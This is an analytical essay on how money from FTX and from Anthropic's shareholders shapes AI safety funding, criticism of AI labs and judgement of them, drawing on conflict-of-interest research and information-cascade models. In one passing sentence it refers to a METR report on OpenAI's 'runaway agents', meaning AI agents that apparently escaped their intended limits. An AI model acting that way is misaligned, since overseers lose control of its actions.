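In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation opened the Future Fund, which funded work on humanity's long-term prospects and listed AI first among its interests. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start effective altruism, advised it. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, or about $33 million a month. At that rate, it committed as much in four days as Open Philanthropy had in its three-year grant to MIRI in 2017.

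In April 2022 a forum writer complained that applicants were pretending to care about the movement's causes to get easy grants. The writer had also heard of online groups that swapped tips on gaming the selection process. In late 2025 another forum member thought the community had barely begun to discuss how so much money was affecting it when the money disappeared.

FTX's funding disappeared in November 2022. The company had secretly passed customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and couldn't pay customers when they asked for their money back. The Future Fund's staff resigned within days. One commenter recalled that money for AI safety had perhaps doubled that year, and that many people had quit their jobs to start organisations and then had to compete for the old amount of funding. The commenter guessed that hundreds of people might have made career decisions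 they came to regret. Some groups had to return money they had received. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

Two months before FTX collapsed, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about the risks and timing of advanced AI. The prizes rewarded disagreement about research, but nobody had a similar incentive to look into the fund's donor.

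### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

In March 2023 Time magazine reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried at Alameda had warned several of the movement's leaders about him, starting in 2018. A group of senior staff, including a co-founder, had left the firm in spring 2018 after failing to push him out. They considered him dishonest and thought he ran the company without proper financial controls. According to Time's sources, MacAskill was among those who heard about their concerns. But the former staff told Time they had not foreseen a fraud on the scale of FTX.

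Effective Ventures hired a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. It announced that the lawyers had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the criminal fraud, but it did not publish their full report. The finding matters because some critics had suspected worse, but it does not show whether leaders who had heard the earlier complaints dealt with them sensibly.

Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, surveyed the movement's members soon after FTX collapsed. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, though most still trusted its organisations. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent all members. If the figures are roughly right, many people blamed individual leaders more than the organisations those leaders ran.

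Defenders of the leaders often point out that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, a leading venture capital firm, and Temasek, Singapore's state investor, both employ people to examine companies, yet together they lost almost $500 million on FTX. A charity with a handful of grantmakers could hardly have uncovered a crime that these investors missed.

This is a good defence against the charge that leaders should have detected a crime, since they would have needed FTX's bank records or a confession from one of the few people who knew. Poor governance was much easier to find. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy and had earlier wound up the energy company Enron, found that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. A cautious grantmaker could have asked Bankman-Fried who sat on his board, how often it met and who audited the accounts. The answers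 wouldn't have proved fraud, but they would have been a reason not to let a movement's budget and reputation depend so heavily on him.

Investors also had less to lose. Venture capital firms expect many of their bets to fail, and when FTX failed, they lost the money they had put in. Effective altruists had publicly held up Bankman-Fried as an example of how to earn money for good causes, so they lost credibility as well. They could also have consulted his friends and former colleagues, several of whom had already volunteered their opinions.

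In 2018 Alameda was a small company, and founders of small companies often fall out and say terrible things about one another. A leader who heard one side of the dispute could reasonably have suspended judgement. But the leaders had four years to learn more, and their reasons to do so grew as Bankman-Fried became richer and the movement came to depend on him.

FTX also put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares two years later for more than $1.3 billion and used the proceeds to help repay customers. Anthropic's founders have distanced themselves from effective altruism since the scandal, according to CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026).

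### What Anthropic's shareholders have promised

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares rose as high as $115.10 on the first day of trading, fell to $73.85 within a week, and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, when the company was worth about $1.63 trillion.

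Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal stakes. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. At the listing price, the estimate was $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), written for Fortune, describes the promises and collects estimates of their size. The table shows each estimate recalculated at the price of 3 December.

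| Source of money | Published estimate | At $122.18 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | $103 billion | Anthropic has put the shares into a company it wholly owns |
| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion at $95 | $30 billion | Staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $53 billion at $95 | $68 billion | Up to three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, one for newer staff |
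| The founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 | $165 billion | "Voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with recipients undecided |

That makes about $366 billion. It won't all arrive, and most of it will probably go to causes other than AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might support nonprofits, pay certain groups of people directly, or help workers who lose out to AI. It also says it won't spend the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving. But the AI safety field is so small that even a small fraction of the money would transform it. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, one of the largest sources of grants in the field, gave a little over $140 million in 2025. A tenth of one per cent of $366 billion would be more than two and a half times as much.

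There are good reasons to think the founders are sincere. Dario Amodei signed a public pledge in 2010 to give away at least 10% of his income, long before he had a fortune, and CNN reports that he wrote about donating $10,000 through GiveWell while he was a graduate student. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its share donation scheme. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Staff who put shares into a donor-advised fund can leave them there indefinitely, because US law doesn't require such funds to pay anything out.

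Amodei lists the Public Benefit Fund among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Setting aside 5% of the company does cost the other shareholders something, but Anthropic owns the fund and has not yet explained who will run it, so for now it still controls the shares. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition would become possible at $124.50 a share, only about 2% above the price on 3 December.

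The comparison with FTX is partly unfair, because Anthropic has customers, published accounts and regulators who can punish it for misleading investors, and nobody has accused it of stealing deposits. But as with FTX, many nonprofits may come to plan around the value of one company. Anthropic shares worth $10 million at their peak on the first day of trading were worth about $6.4 million six days later. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals and hopes for some of this money, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

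### How concentrated the funding already is

The AI safety community has learned this less well than Shorb suggests. Early in 2025 Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, mostly on the advice of what is now Coefficient Giving. Many organisations got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. Todd called this an extreme degree of centralisation.

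Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, research on whether digital minds can suffer, and organisations tied to the rationalist community, including MIRI and Habryka's LessWrong. There is no evidence that criticism of any lab influenced the decision, and each of these choices may have been right. But few other donors were ready to step in, so Good Ventures was in effect deciding what got funded across the whole field.

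Only a few people make these decisions. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, who handled an average of about $47 million a year each. One of its staff estimated that between 30 and 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Tyler John, a grantmaker elsewhere, complained that good proposals were going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them.

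Money from Anthropic's staff could help a great deal with this. A private donor can pay for lobbying or controversial campaigns that a foundation can't or won't fund, and doesn't have to wait for three overworked investigators. Coefficient Giving has asked for more independent funders. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because they include work that Good Ventures is badly placed to support. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

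But several thousand donors are much better than one only if they think for themselves. Goldman's argument about agreement among experts also applies to donors, since a second donor adds little if he gives to whatever the first one chooses. Anthropic's staff share an employer, many friends and often advisers on where to give. Transformer reports that about 30 of them registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from the four other leading US labs combined. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, reports former employees saying that the company's view of existential risk was hard to contradict when talking to colleagues.

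Moskovitz and Tuna also held a stake in Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. This deals well with the worry that they might go easy on the company to get richer. But they haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether any group that criticises or evaluates Anthropic now depends on those shares. Transformer, which has reported at length on the Anthropic money, tells its readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That disclosure is useful, and it also shows how hard it is to find an informed observer with no connection to the donors or the company.

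### How a donor can soften criticism without asking

In early 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic's wealth could capture the groups that are supposed to check the company, even if every donor had good motives. The argument doesn't depend on donors complaining to the groups they fund. Suppose a researcher named Maya runs a ten-person group that studies whether AI labs keep their safety promises, and she needs $2 million for next year.

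Maya first has to reach a donor. Newly rich engineers have little time to read proposals, so they ask a colleague or a philanthropic adviser which safety groups are good. They will tend to hear about groups that test models, because Anthropic's staff use such work and respect the people who do it. The engineers are less likely to hear about a group that wants governments to stop companies from training larger models. They then give to what seems most useful to them. Maya's chances already depend on whether her work makes sense to people who chose to join a frontier lab, even though nobody has excluded her.

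Then she writes her application. She has two worthwhile projects in mind, one on how labs detect dangerous behaviour in their models and one on whether Anthropic misled California's legislators. She leads with the first because a donor who works at Anthropic will find it easier to like, and she puts off the second until the group has more money. If asked whether the donor had influenced her research, she could truthfully say that the subject had never come up.

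Revocable pledges make this worse. If Maya publishes something unwelcome, a donor who might give next year can change their mind without explaining why, while one who has already given can't take the money back. The founders' $165 billion can still be withheld, so it could affect behaviour for years before any of it reaches a nonprofit, and even if it never does. Shorb says that his charity has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" with potential donors at Anthropic. That is polite, and his work with wild animals doesn't threaten the company. Maya would find it hard to treat the same people that way while accusing their employer of misleading a legislature.

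Grantmakers can become cautious as well. One forum commenter described an adviser whose clients include both Anthropic employees and people with no connection to AI. If the adviser suggests that the other clients fund a campaign for an AI pause, the Anthropic employees may feel that their own donations indirectly support it by freeing up other people's money. The adviser might then stop recommending such campaigns to anyone.

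The effects on the field could build up slowly. Suppose that groups whose work suits Anthropic spend $80 million a year and groups that want binding limits on it spend $20 million. If the first group's spending grows by 30% a year and the second's by 5%, after five years they will spend about $297 million and $26 million. No critic will have lost a grant, and all of them will have more money than before. But the critics' share of the field's spending will have fallen from 20% to 8%, and their share of its jobs, conferences and advice to governments will have fallen roughly in line.

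The forum writer described what could happen and gave no example of a group suppressing a finding to please Anthropic's staff. The comparison was with drug companies that pay for research on their own products, and the evidence there is strong, as in Goldman's figures on cancer drugs. But a drug company usually pays directly for the study in question and knows which answer it wants. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were afraid of AI, and some of them may well pay for work that would slow their employer down.

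### Predictions and counterforces

To the forum writer's credit, the essay included predictions that readers can check in about 2031. If the worry is justified, the writer expects that:

- money from Anthropic's shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits
- groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry

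The writer will admit being wrong if, by then, more than half of the funding comes from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings are leading to binding limits on Anthropic.

These predictions are better than nothing, as the writer also said, but they don't test quite the same thing. If the 40% figure proved right, it would show that the field depends on Anthropic's shareholders, but that could easily happen without anyone softening a report. Slow growth among campaigners for binding limits would be more telling, though donors might simply have concluded that those campaigns weren't working. The prediction about METR is the weakest, since a single organisation can grow or shrink because of one good hire or one bad year. Judging by its recent fundraising, METR is not short of money so far. The writer also had no figures for how much of the field's funding already came from Anthropic's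 staff, and without them nobody will be able to say how much has changed.

A more direct test would compare what organisations publish before and after they receive the money. Somebody could list every group that got a large grant from Anthropic's staff in 2027 and count how often each criticised the company in the two years before the grant and the two years after. Groups that applied and were turned down would make a useful comparison. The test would miss studies that someone like Maya never proposed, but its results would be much harder to explain away than a growth rate.

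The essay also lists several things that might prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, through Britain's and America's AI institutes and the European bodies that enforce the AI Act. Large foundations with no ties to effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur, Sloan and Templeton, have begun to fund work on AI. Anthropic's staff disagree with one another, and some reportedly dislike the new version of its scaling policy. The funders who handle the money may already have good rules on conflicts of interest, but the writer had not been able to find out whether they do.

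Government money is probably the most important of these because an official at a public institute doesn't need a donation from anyone. But one per cent of what Anthropic's shareholders have promised is about $3.7 billion, and no foundation or government has offered AI safety groups anything close to that. The OpenAI Foundation is rich enough to make a difference, but a group that took its money to avoid depending on Anthropic would depend on another frontier lab instead.

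Other critics expect something worse than self-censorship. One forum commenter, who considers Anthropic as reckless as its competitors, predicted that the money would pay for "armies" of technical researchers whose work reassures the public while the race continues. On this view, even honest research does harm if it makes a dangerous technology look manageable. To accept this fully, you would have to believe that the alignment problem is close to unsolvable. It is easier to accept that technical research appeals to people who build AI for a living, and that political campaigns to restrain their industry will probably stay short of money.

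### Safeguards

The simplest proposal is disclosure, which would take little effort. One commenter suggested that nonprofits should say how much of their money, if any, comes from people who work at a frontier lab or have much of their wealth in AI shares. Another called this the bare minimum and wanted members of the community to disclose their own investments too. Disclosure lets readers discount a group's conclusions, as Open Philanthropy's readers could in 2017 when it explained its grant to OpenAI, but it doesn't make the group more willing to publish awkward conclusions.

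Longer grants would help more. If Maya's group gets $2 million for one year, she has to ask for more within months of publishing anything critical. With $10 million for five years, paid in advance, she can publish several critical reports before she needs the donor again. But a bad organisation would get the same protection. A funder that always committed for five years would have to be much surer of its judgement at the start than Open Philanthropy was about MIRI in 2016. For watchdogs, the extra money wasted on bad organisations is probably worth accepting, because a watchdog that has to please its funders isn't much use.

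Separate money for critics would address selection, which a long grant doesn't. Anthropic's staff could put 1% of their pledged shares, worth about $300 million in early December, into a fund for people who investigate frontier labs. They would have to give up any say in who receives it, because donors who pick their own critics will naturally pick ones who seem reasonable to them. As with the pollution auditors in Gujarat, someone else could choose the recipients, perhaps a panel with no shares in any lab, though finding qualified people without such shares would take some effort.

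The founders could also make their pledge binding, which a forum commenter had proposed as a project while admitting that the subject was sensitive. If they transferred their shares to an independent foundation, its trustees could fund groups that the founders dislike. The trustees could also sell the shares, after which a fall in Anthropic's price would no longer threaten the groups that depend on the shares for funding. The terms of the listing may require the founders to wait up to a year before selling, but nothing prevents them from saying now that they will do so.

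### Taking a job at Anthropic: Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Coxon

Money also affects people more directly when they leave a funder or nonprofit to work for a lab. Karnofsky has done so, and his household has a large stake in Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder, and NDTV reports that each co-founder was worth about $20 billion soon after the listing. If she keeps her pledge in full, she will still have about $4 billion.

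He has a point that nobody would have thought him neutral at a nonprofit either. But at Open Philanthropy, colleagues and a board without his family ties could overrule him on Anthropic. His employer has no similar reason to correct a bias in its own favour.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent almost seven years investigating AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains his reasons at length and says that companies like Anthropic are building technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

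He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, mainly because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the newest models and sharing evidence of danger. He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when they would seriously hurt its business. He also thinks it can be right for someone to work on safety at a harmful company if their own contribution is good.

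Carlsmith then considers how the job might distort his judgement. He negotiated the right to publish on AI without approval when speaking only for himself, unless he is writing about his work at Anthropic. He still expects some pressure, because people hesitate to embarrass their colleagues. He plans to keep talking to people with different views, but won't promise to resist every argument that brings him closer to his colleagues' opinions, since some of those arguments may be right. He also means to live so that he would be financially comfortable if he quit or the shares collapsed.

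These are sensible precautions, and few people who join a lab explain themselves so fully. But they depend almost entirely on Carlsmith noticing when something has gone wrong, and a gradual change of mind is hard to notice. His judgement of the frontier promise may be a small example. He writes that if Anthropic made a commitment and broke it, that would count against the company, but that benefiting from a reluctance that was sincere but didn't last is "different from breaking a promise". The distinction is fair, but it is also the reading most favourable to his new employer, and readers can't tell whether he would have drawn it as readily a year earlier.

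One reader asked why he was willing to take shares when his work might one day lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to release. An Anthropic employee replied in the comments about his own case. He had pledged half of his shares to charity, and he couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He believed that social surroundings distort people's views far more, so choosing whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters perhaps ten times as much as owning shares. Another reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably worry about this.

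He also argued that even without his own shares, he would have almost the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because his colleagues hold far more shares and would give to very similar causes. He meant this as a reason not to worry about one person's equity, but it confirms that Anthropic's donors may behave like a single donor. It also shows why giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If delaying a dangerous model cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the promised donations would shrink by about $37 billion. An employee who cares about malaria or animal suffering might then sincerely feel that the delay was killing people, and not suspect his own motive as a selfish employee would.

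Someone who leaves a lab and warns about it usually has something to lose, so the warning can be good evidence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of an AI catastrophe. Wilcox (2026) objects in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column for Blaze Media, that the warning looked spontaneous even though a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. Wilcox presents this as part of a well-funded campaign to frighten Washington into rules that suit Anthropic.

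Hiring help with publicity doesn't make a warning false or insincere. Anyone who leaves a trillion-dollar company and wants the public to listen will probably need some. It would be useful to know who paid the firm, because a funder may have had its own reasons for wanting Coxon heard. It would be just as useful to know what he did with his shares. If he gave up unvested shares by leaving, his resignation cost him money. If he still owns vested ones, he is warning the public about a company whose success would make him richer. Either would be evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right about the danger.

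Almost all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press coverage. This should make the company easier to check in one way, because an engineer with several million dollars can afford to resign in protest and not work in the industry again. But most employees can't sell the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, and until then they have an unusually strong reason to hope that nobody publishes anything alarming about the company.

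## Why good opinion runs ahead of the evidence

Money can't be the whole reason people think well of Anthropic, because many of its admirers own no shares in it and will never ask its staff for a grant. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus gives four reasons why sympathetic outsiders rate the company too highly. They compare it with worse companies, they hear little criticism from people who depend on the labs, they underestimate the pressures on its staff, and they treat a large organisation as if it were a person. The essay is for readers who already worry about AI but don't know the people involved. Brangus knows them, and bases much of the essay on what friends and acquaintances have said in private, without giving names or numbers. The essay is therefore more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for proving them, but some can be tested against what happened at OpenAI, FTX and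 elsewhere.

### Comparison with worse rivals

Brangus thinks Anthropic is more responsible and more principled than OpenAI and xAI, and isn't sure how it compares with Google DeepMind. But Brangus objects to people judging Anthropic by comparison with these companies, arguing that if four companies were opening portals to let in superior beings from another dimension, nobody would be reassured to learn that one of them sometimes lobbied for portal regulation.

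Comparing companies is useful for some decisions. A researcher who is going to work at a frontier lab in any case should want to know which one behaves best. But a legislator deciding whether the industry needs a law has to judge companies against what safety requires, because even the best one may fall well short of it. Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index with a C+, so someone who remembers only the ranking will think too well of the company.

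This mechanism fits Anthropic best, since many of its supporters turned to it after OpenAI disappointed them. It hardly fits FTX, whose admirers praised Bankman-Fried's giving, not how his exchange compared with others. It also didn't help the Singularity Institute in 2012, when Karnofsky compared the institute with everything else a donor might do with the money, including waiting, and judged it much more harshly as a result.

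### What people with access leave out

Safety researchers often need early access to a lab's models, or hope to work with the lab later. Many have told Brangus that they criticise the labs less in public for this reason. Readers then mistake this silence for approval. One of Brangus's better-known friends complained that whenever they don't criticise somebody, people assume they are a huge fan. People also read too much into praise for one good decision, and Anthropic's employees sometimes cite such praise as evidence that the whole company is great.

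There is better documentation for this than private conversations. In their report on OpenAI's runaway agents, METR's investigators admitted that their wish not to discourage future invitations had affected their drafting. Omega stayed anonymous because its authors thought signing would be professionally unwise. (OpenAI's former staff had a contract to keep them quiet.)

A lab can also filter out criticism before outsiders see it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look. The employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but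 if they are right, OpenAI's publications could mislead readers even if every one were accurate. Suppose its researchers finish five reassuring studies and five alarming ones, and it publishes all five reassuring studies but only two of the alarming ones. Outsiders would see seven honest papers, five of them reassuring, although the full set of findings was evenly split.

People do still criticise the labs in public. METR contradicted Anthropic's August risk report in November, even though six METR staff already had desks at the company. Samin, Lovely, Calvin and Mowshowitz, who don't need Anthropic's permission for anything, have all criticised it at length. The mechanism probably has most effect on the people who know most, so much of the public criticism comes from writers working from leaks and old web pages.

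### Pressure on staff, and friendship with a company

Brangus thinks Anthropic's employees are badly placed to judge how well the company is doing at making AI safe, even though some are brilliant and highly principled. They have shares worth millions and, "maybe worse", close friends at work. In Brangus's view, selling out usually feels like working with your friends on something important. Brangus also has the impression that Anthropic's staff frown on severe criticism of the company. Outsiders often treat employees as the best witnesses to what a lab is like.

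The support OpenAI staff showed for Altman when they rebelled in November 2023 is a good example of testimony that needed discounting. It seemed to be strong evidence in his favour because they knew him far better than outsiders did. But many of them also had savings and careers that depended on the company surviving the week.

In the case of FTX, however, pressure on staff can't explain why the movement's leaders continued to think well of Bankman-Fried. Some of his early colleagues at Alameda left in 2018 and warned the leaders about him, even though they had plenty to lose.

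The fourth reason, and the hardest to pin down, is a sense of being on the same side. Few people would call Anthropic a friend, but Brangus thinks many count its staff as "our guys" and expect them to do better than strangers when things get difficult. Anthropic is large enough to contain people with conflicting aims, and Brangus expects some parts of it to make sacrifices on principle and others to break promises. An outsider who can only trust or distrust the whole company can't account for both. Shlegeris made almost the same point when he called trust in Anthropic a type error.

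Personal ties also contribute to this good opinion. METR emerged from Paul Christiano's nonprofit. Transformer reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith.

OpenAI shows how trust based on friendship can outlast the reasons for it. When Open Philanthropy backed the lab in 2017, Karnofsky had excellent reasons to think well of his housemates Amodei and Christiano, who worked there. But those were reasons to trust two people, and when both later left, OpenAI should have lost any goodwill it had gained from employing them. Friendship doesn't always prevent criticism, however. In 2016 Open Philanthropy published a lukewarm verdict on MIRI's research, even though its advisers moved in the same small circle as MIRI.

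### The halo effect

The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression colour judgements of particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students at the University of Michigan a seven-minute video interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him being warm, saying he enjoyed class discussion and set essays that his students found useful. The other half saw him being cold, discouraging discussion and giving weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

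The students liked the warm lecturer much more, giving him an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale against 3.18 for the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, and a large majority of the second group found it irritating.

To check whether he really did look better in the warm version, perhaps because he smiled more, Nisbett and Wilson showed both videos without sound to 34 other students. They rated his looks and mannerisms almost equally in the two, so it was what he said that had changed how he looked to people who heard him.

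The students didn't notice that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said it had not. Others were asked whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version thought so, which had cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that rules on conflicts of interest should not rely on people's assurances that their judgement is independent, however virtuous they are. That applies to the Anthropic employee who couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares in an argument at work. He may well be right, but his memory isn't much evidence either way.

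Related experiments have mostly found an effect, though none of the following repeated the original exactly.

- In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people who had been led to expect a warm lecturer rated him a more effective teacher.
- Behrmann (2019), in *The Halo Effect as a Teaching Tool for Fostering Research-Based Learning*, gave 444 student teachers a description of a schoolboy who was either athletic or overweight. That one detail shifted 14 of 18 ratings of the boy, before any correction for running so many tests.
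- Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn’t look like a philosopher. . .?*, found a halo effect among 246 people judging a philosophy essay. A good mood increased it and a bad mood eliminated it.
- Makin, Taylor and Macpherson (2025), in *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, found nothing. They asked 302 students to judge a case of plagiarism and 42 psychologists to judge a case of dubious data analysis, each next to a photograph of the supposed culprit. An attractive face made no difference to the verdicts.

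Makin and colleagues warn that researchers tend to publish studies that find halo effects and forget about those that don't, so the literature probably exaggerates how strong and common the effect is. It seems safe to say that the effect is real and that people can sometimes resist it.

The experiments concern people, but there is some evidence about companies too. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) examines American prosecutions for bribing foreign officials. Companies with a better record of social responsibility paid about $2 million less in fines, although their bribes were no different and they cooperated no more with prosecutors. Hong and Liskovich think a halo effect explains this better than conflicts of interest among the prosecutors. The researchers couldn't assign reputations at random, so the companies with better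 records may also have differed from the others in some way the study didn't measure.

Nisbett and Wilson's students could see the man they were rating, but people judging a frontier lab usually can't see the quality that matters most, which is what it will do when safety requires a large sacrifice. They have to guess from what they can see, so good research papers seem like evidence that the lab will behave well. In the clearest case, many people treated Bankman-Fried's public generosity as a guide to his accounts, which were not public. OpenAI's early reputation also owed a lot to its researchers, but their talent was little guide to how its executives would write an exit agreement.

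Open Philanthropy provided a counterexample in its 2016 review of MIRI, when it admired the institute's early writing on value alignment but still judged its recent research modest. Critics are as prone to this effect as admirers, since a bad impression can spread in the same way. Habryka may have been right that McCandlish lied about Anthropic's severance agreements, but someone who already distrusts a company is more likely to mistake a careless sentence for a lie.

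### A hundred endorsements from two people's evidence

People can also reach a mistaken consensus without any bias. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this happens when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose members of a community take turns saying publicly whether a lab deserves their trust. Before anyone looks into it, the lab is as likely to deserve trust as not. Each person has one private piece of evidence, perhaps from a talk with an employee, which points the right way 70% of the time. If the evidence for and against is evenly balanced, people go with their own.

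Suppose the lab doesn't deserve trust. Ann goes first. She happened to meet an unusually frank employee, so her evidence is misleading and she endorses the lab. Ben has also had a good experience and endorses it too. Carla's evidence is unfavourable, but she can work out that Ann and Ben both had favourable evidence, because Ben would have gone with his own if it had disagreed with Ann's. Their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one, so she endorses the lab, and she is right to do so given what she knows.

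Dev, who is next, realises that Carla would have endorsed the lab whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her endorsement. He is in the same position she was in, and he endorses the lab too, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence and the group therefore stops learning.

If Ben had disagreed with Ann, their verdicts would have cancelled out and Carla would have started afresh, so you can consider people in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other 42% of the time they split and the next pair starts again. Eventually a pair agrees, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. After four people, more than four-fifths of groups are in a cascade.

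| How the group decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person judges alone | 30% |
| People judge in turn and see earlier verdicts | 16% |
| The same, but everyone knows the first person is right 71% of the time | 29% |
| Eleven people judge separately and take a majority vote | 8% |

The original model gives a slightly worse result, because a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin. Ben might then agree only by luck, and the group ends up wrong about 25% of the time.

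Now suppose a hundred people have endorsed the lab, beginning with Ann and Ben. The last 98 endorsements add no information, so a newcomer should be about 84% confident that the lab is trustworthy, the same as after the first two. A newcomer who took the endorsements as a hundred separate judgements would be practically certain. Unlike the followers Goldman warned about, who believe whatever their leader believes, each of the 98 has reasoned correctly.

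The third row of the table uses a variation from a later review. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls somebody with slightly better information a fashion leader. If Ann is right 71% of the time and everybody knows it, Ben follows her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so does everyone else. The group then depends on one person, and its error rate almost doubles. Some courts try to avoid this by having the most junior judges vote first, as the ancient Sanhedrin did.

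Several people and organisations in the AI safety community could play this part. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have reassured people who knew nothing else about the lab, as Hoffman complained at the time. Open Philanthropy itself sharply increased its support for MIRI largely because of one unnamed expert. Research fashions may work similarly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) misguided. According to Transformer, he attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He is only one critic, and many researchers may simply find the subject useful.

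We have no record in any of these cases of who made up their mind first and why, so a cascade is only a possible explanation. Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts of the frontier promise don't fit the pattern, because each man had spoken to Amodei directly. Accusations can also spread by copying, and the rumour that reached Hubinger through two outsiders fits the pattern better.

The model also leaves out things that would help. If people can see one another's evidence as well as their verdicts, the group eventually gets the right answer. Members of this community often publish their reasons at length, so they should do better than Ann and her successors, except where those reasons depend on confidential documents or private talks with staff. Real people also seem more stubborn than the model assumes. Duffy et al. (2019) describe a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, which found that people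 generally give too much weight to their own information and too little to what others do. This can help in a cascade, because people who overrate their own evidence will act on it, and everyone who comes later learns something from their choice.

Cascades should also be fragile. One new piece of public evidence, no better than Carla's, could be enough to make people use their own judgement again. Good opinion of OpenAI was less fragile than that. 80,000 Hours restricted its OpenAI listings only after the exit agreements came out in 2024, although the departures to Anthropic and the board's dismissal of Altman had already given it reason to wonder about the company. Either people didn't see those events as evidence against OpenAI, or something more durable than copying sustained its reputation.

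### "The AI labs have the best scientists"

Reputation matters most when there is little other evidence. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about why the field does so few studies with human participants. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, described a general belief that the labs must be right because they employ "the best scientists". The manager found this very problematic because companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust.

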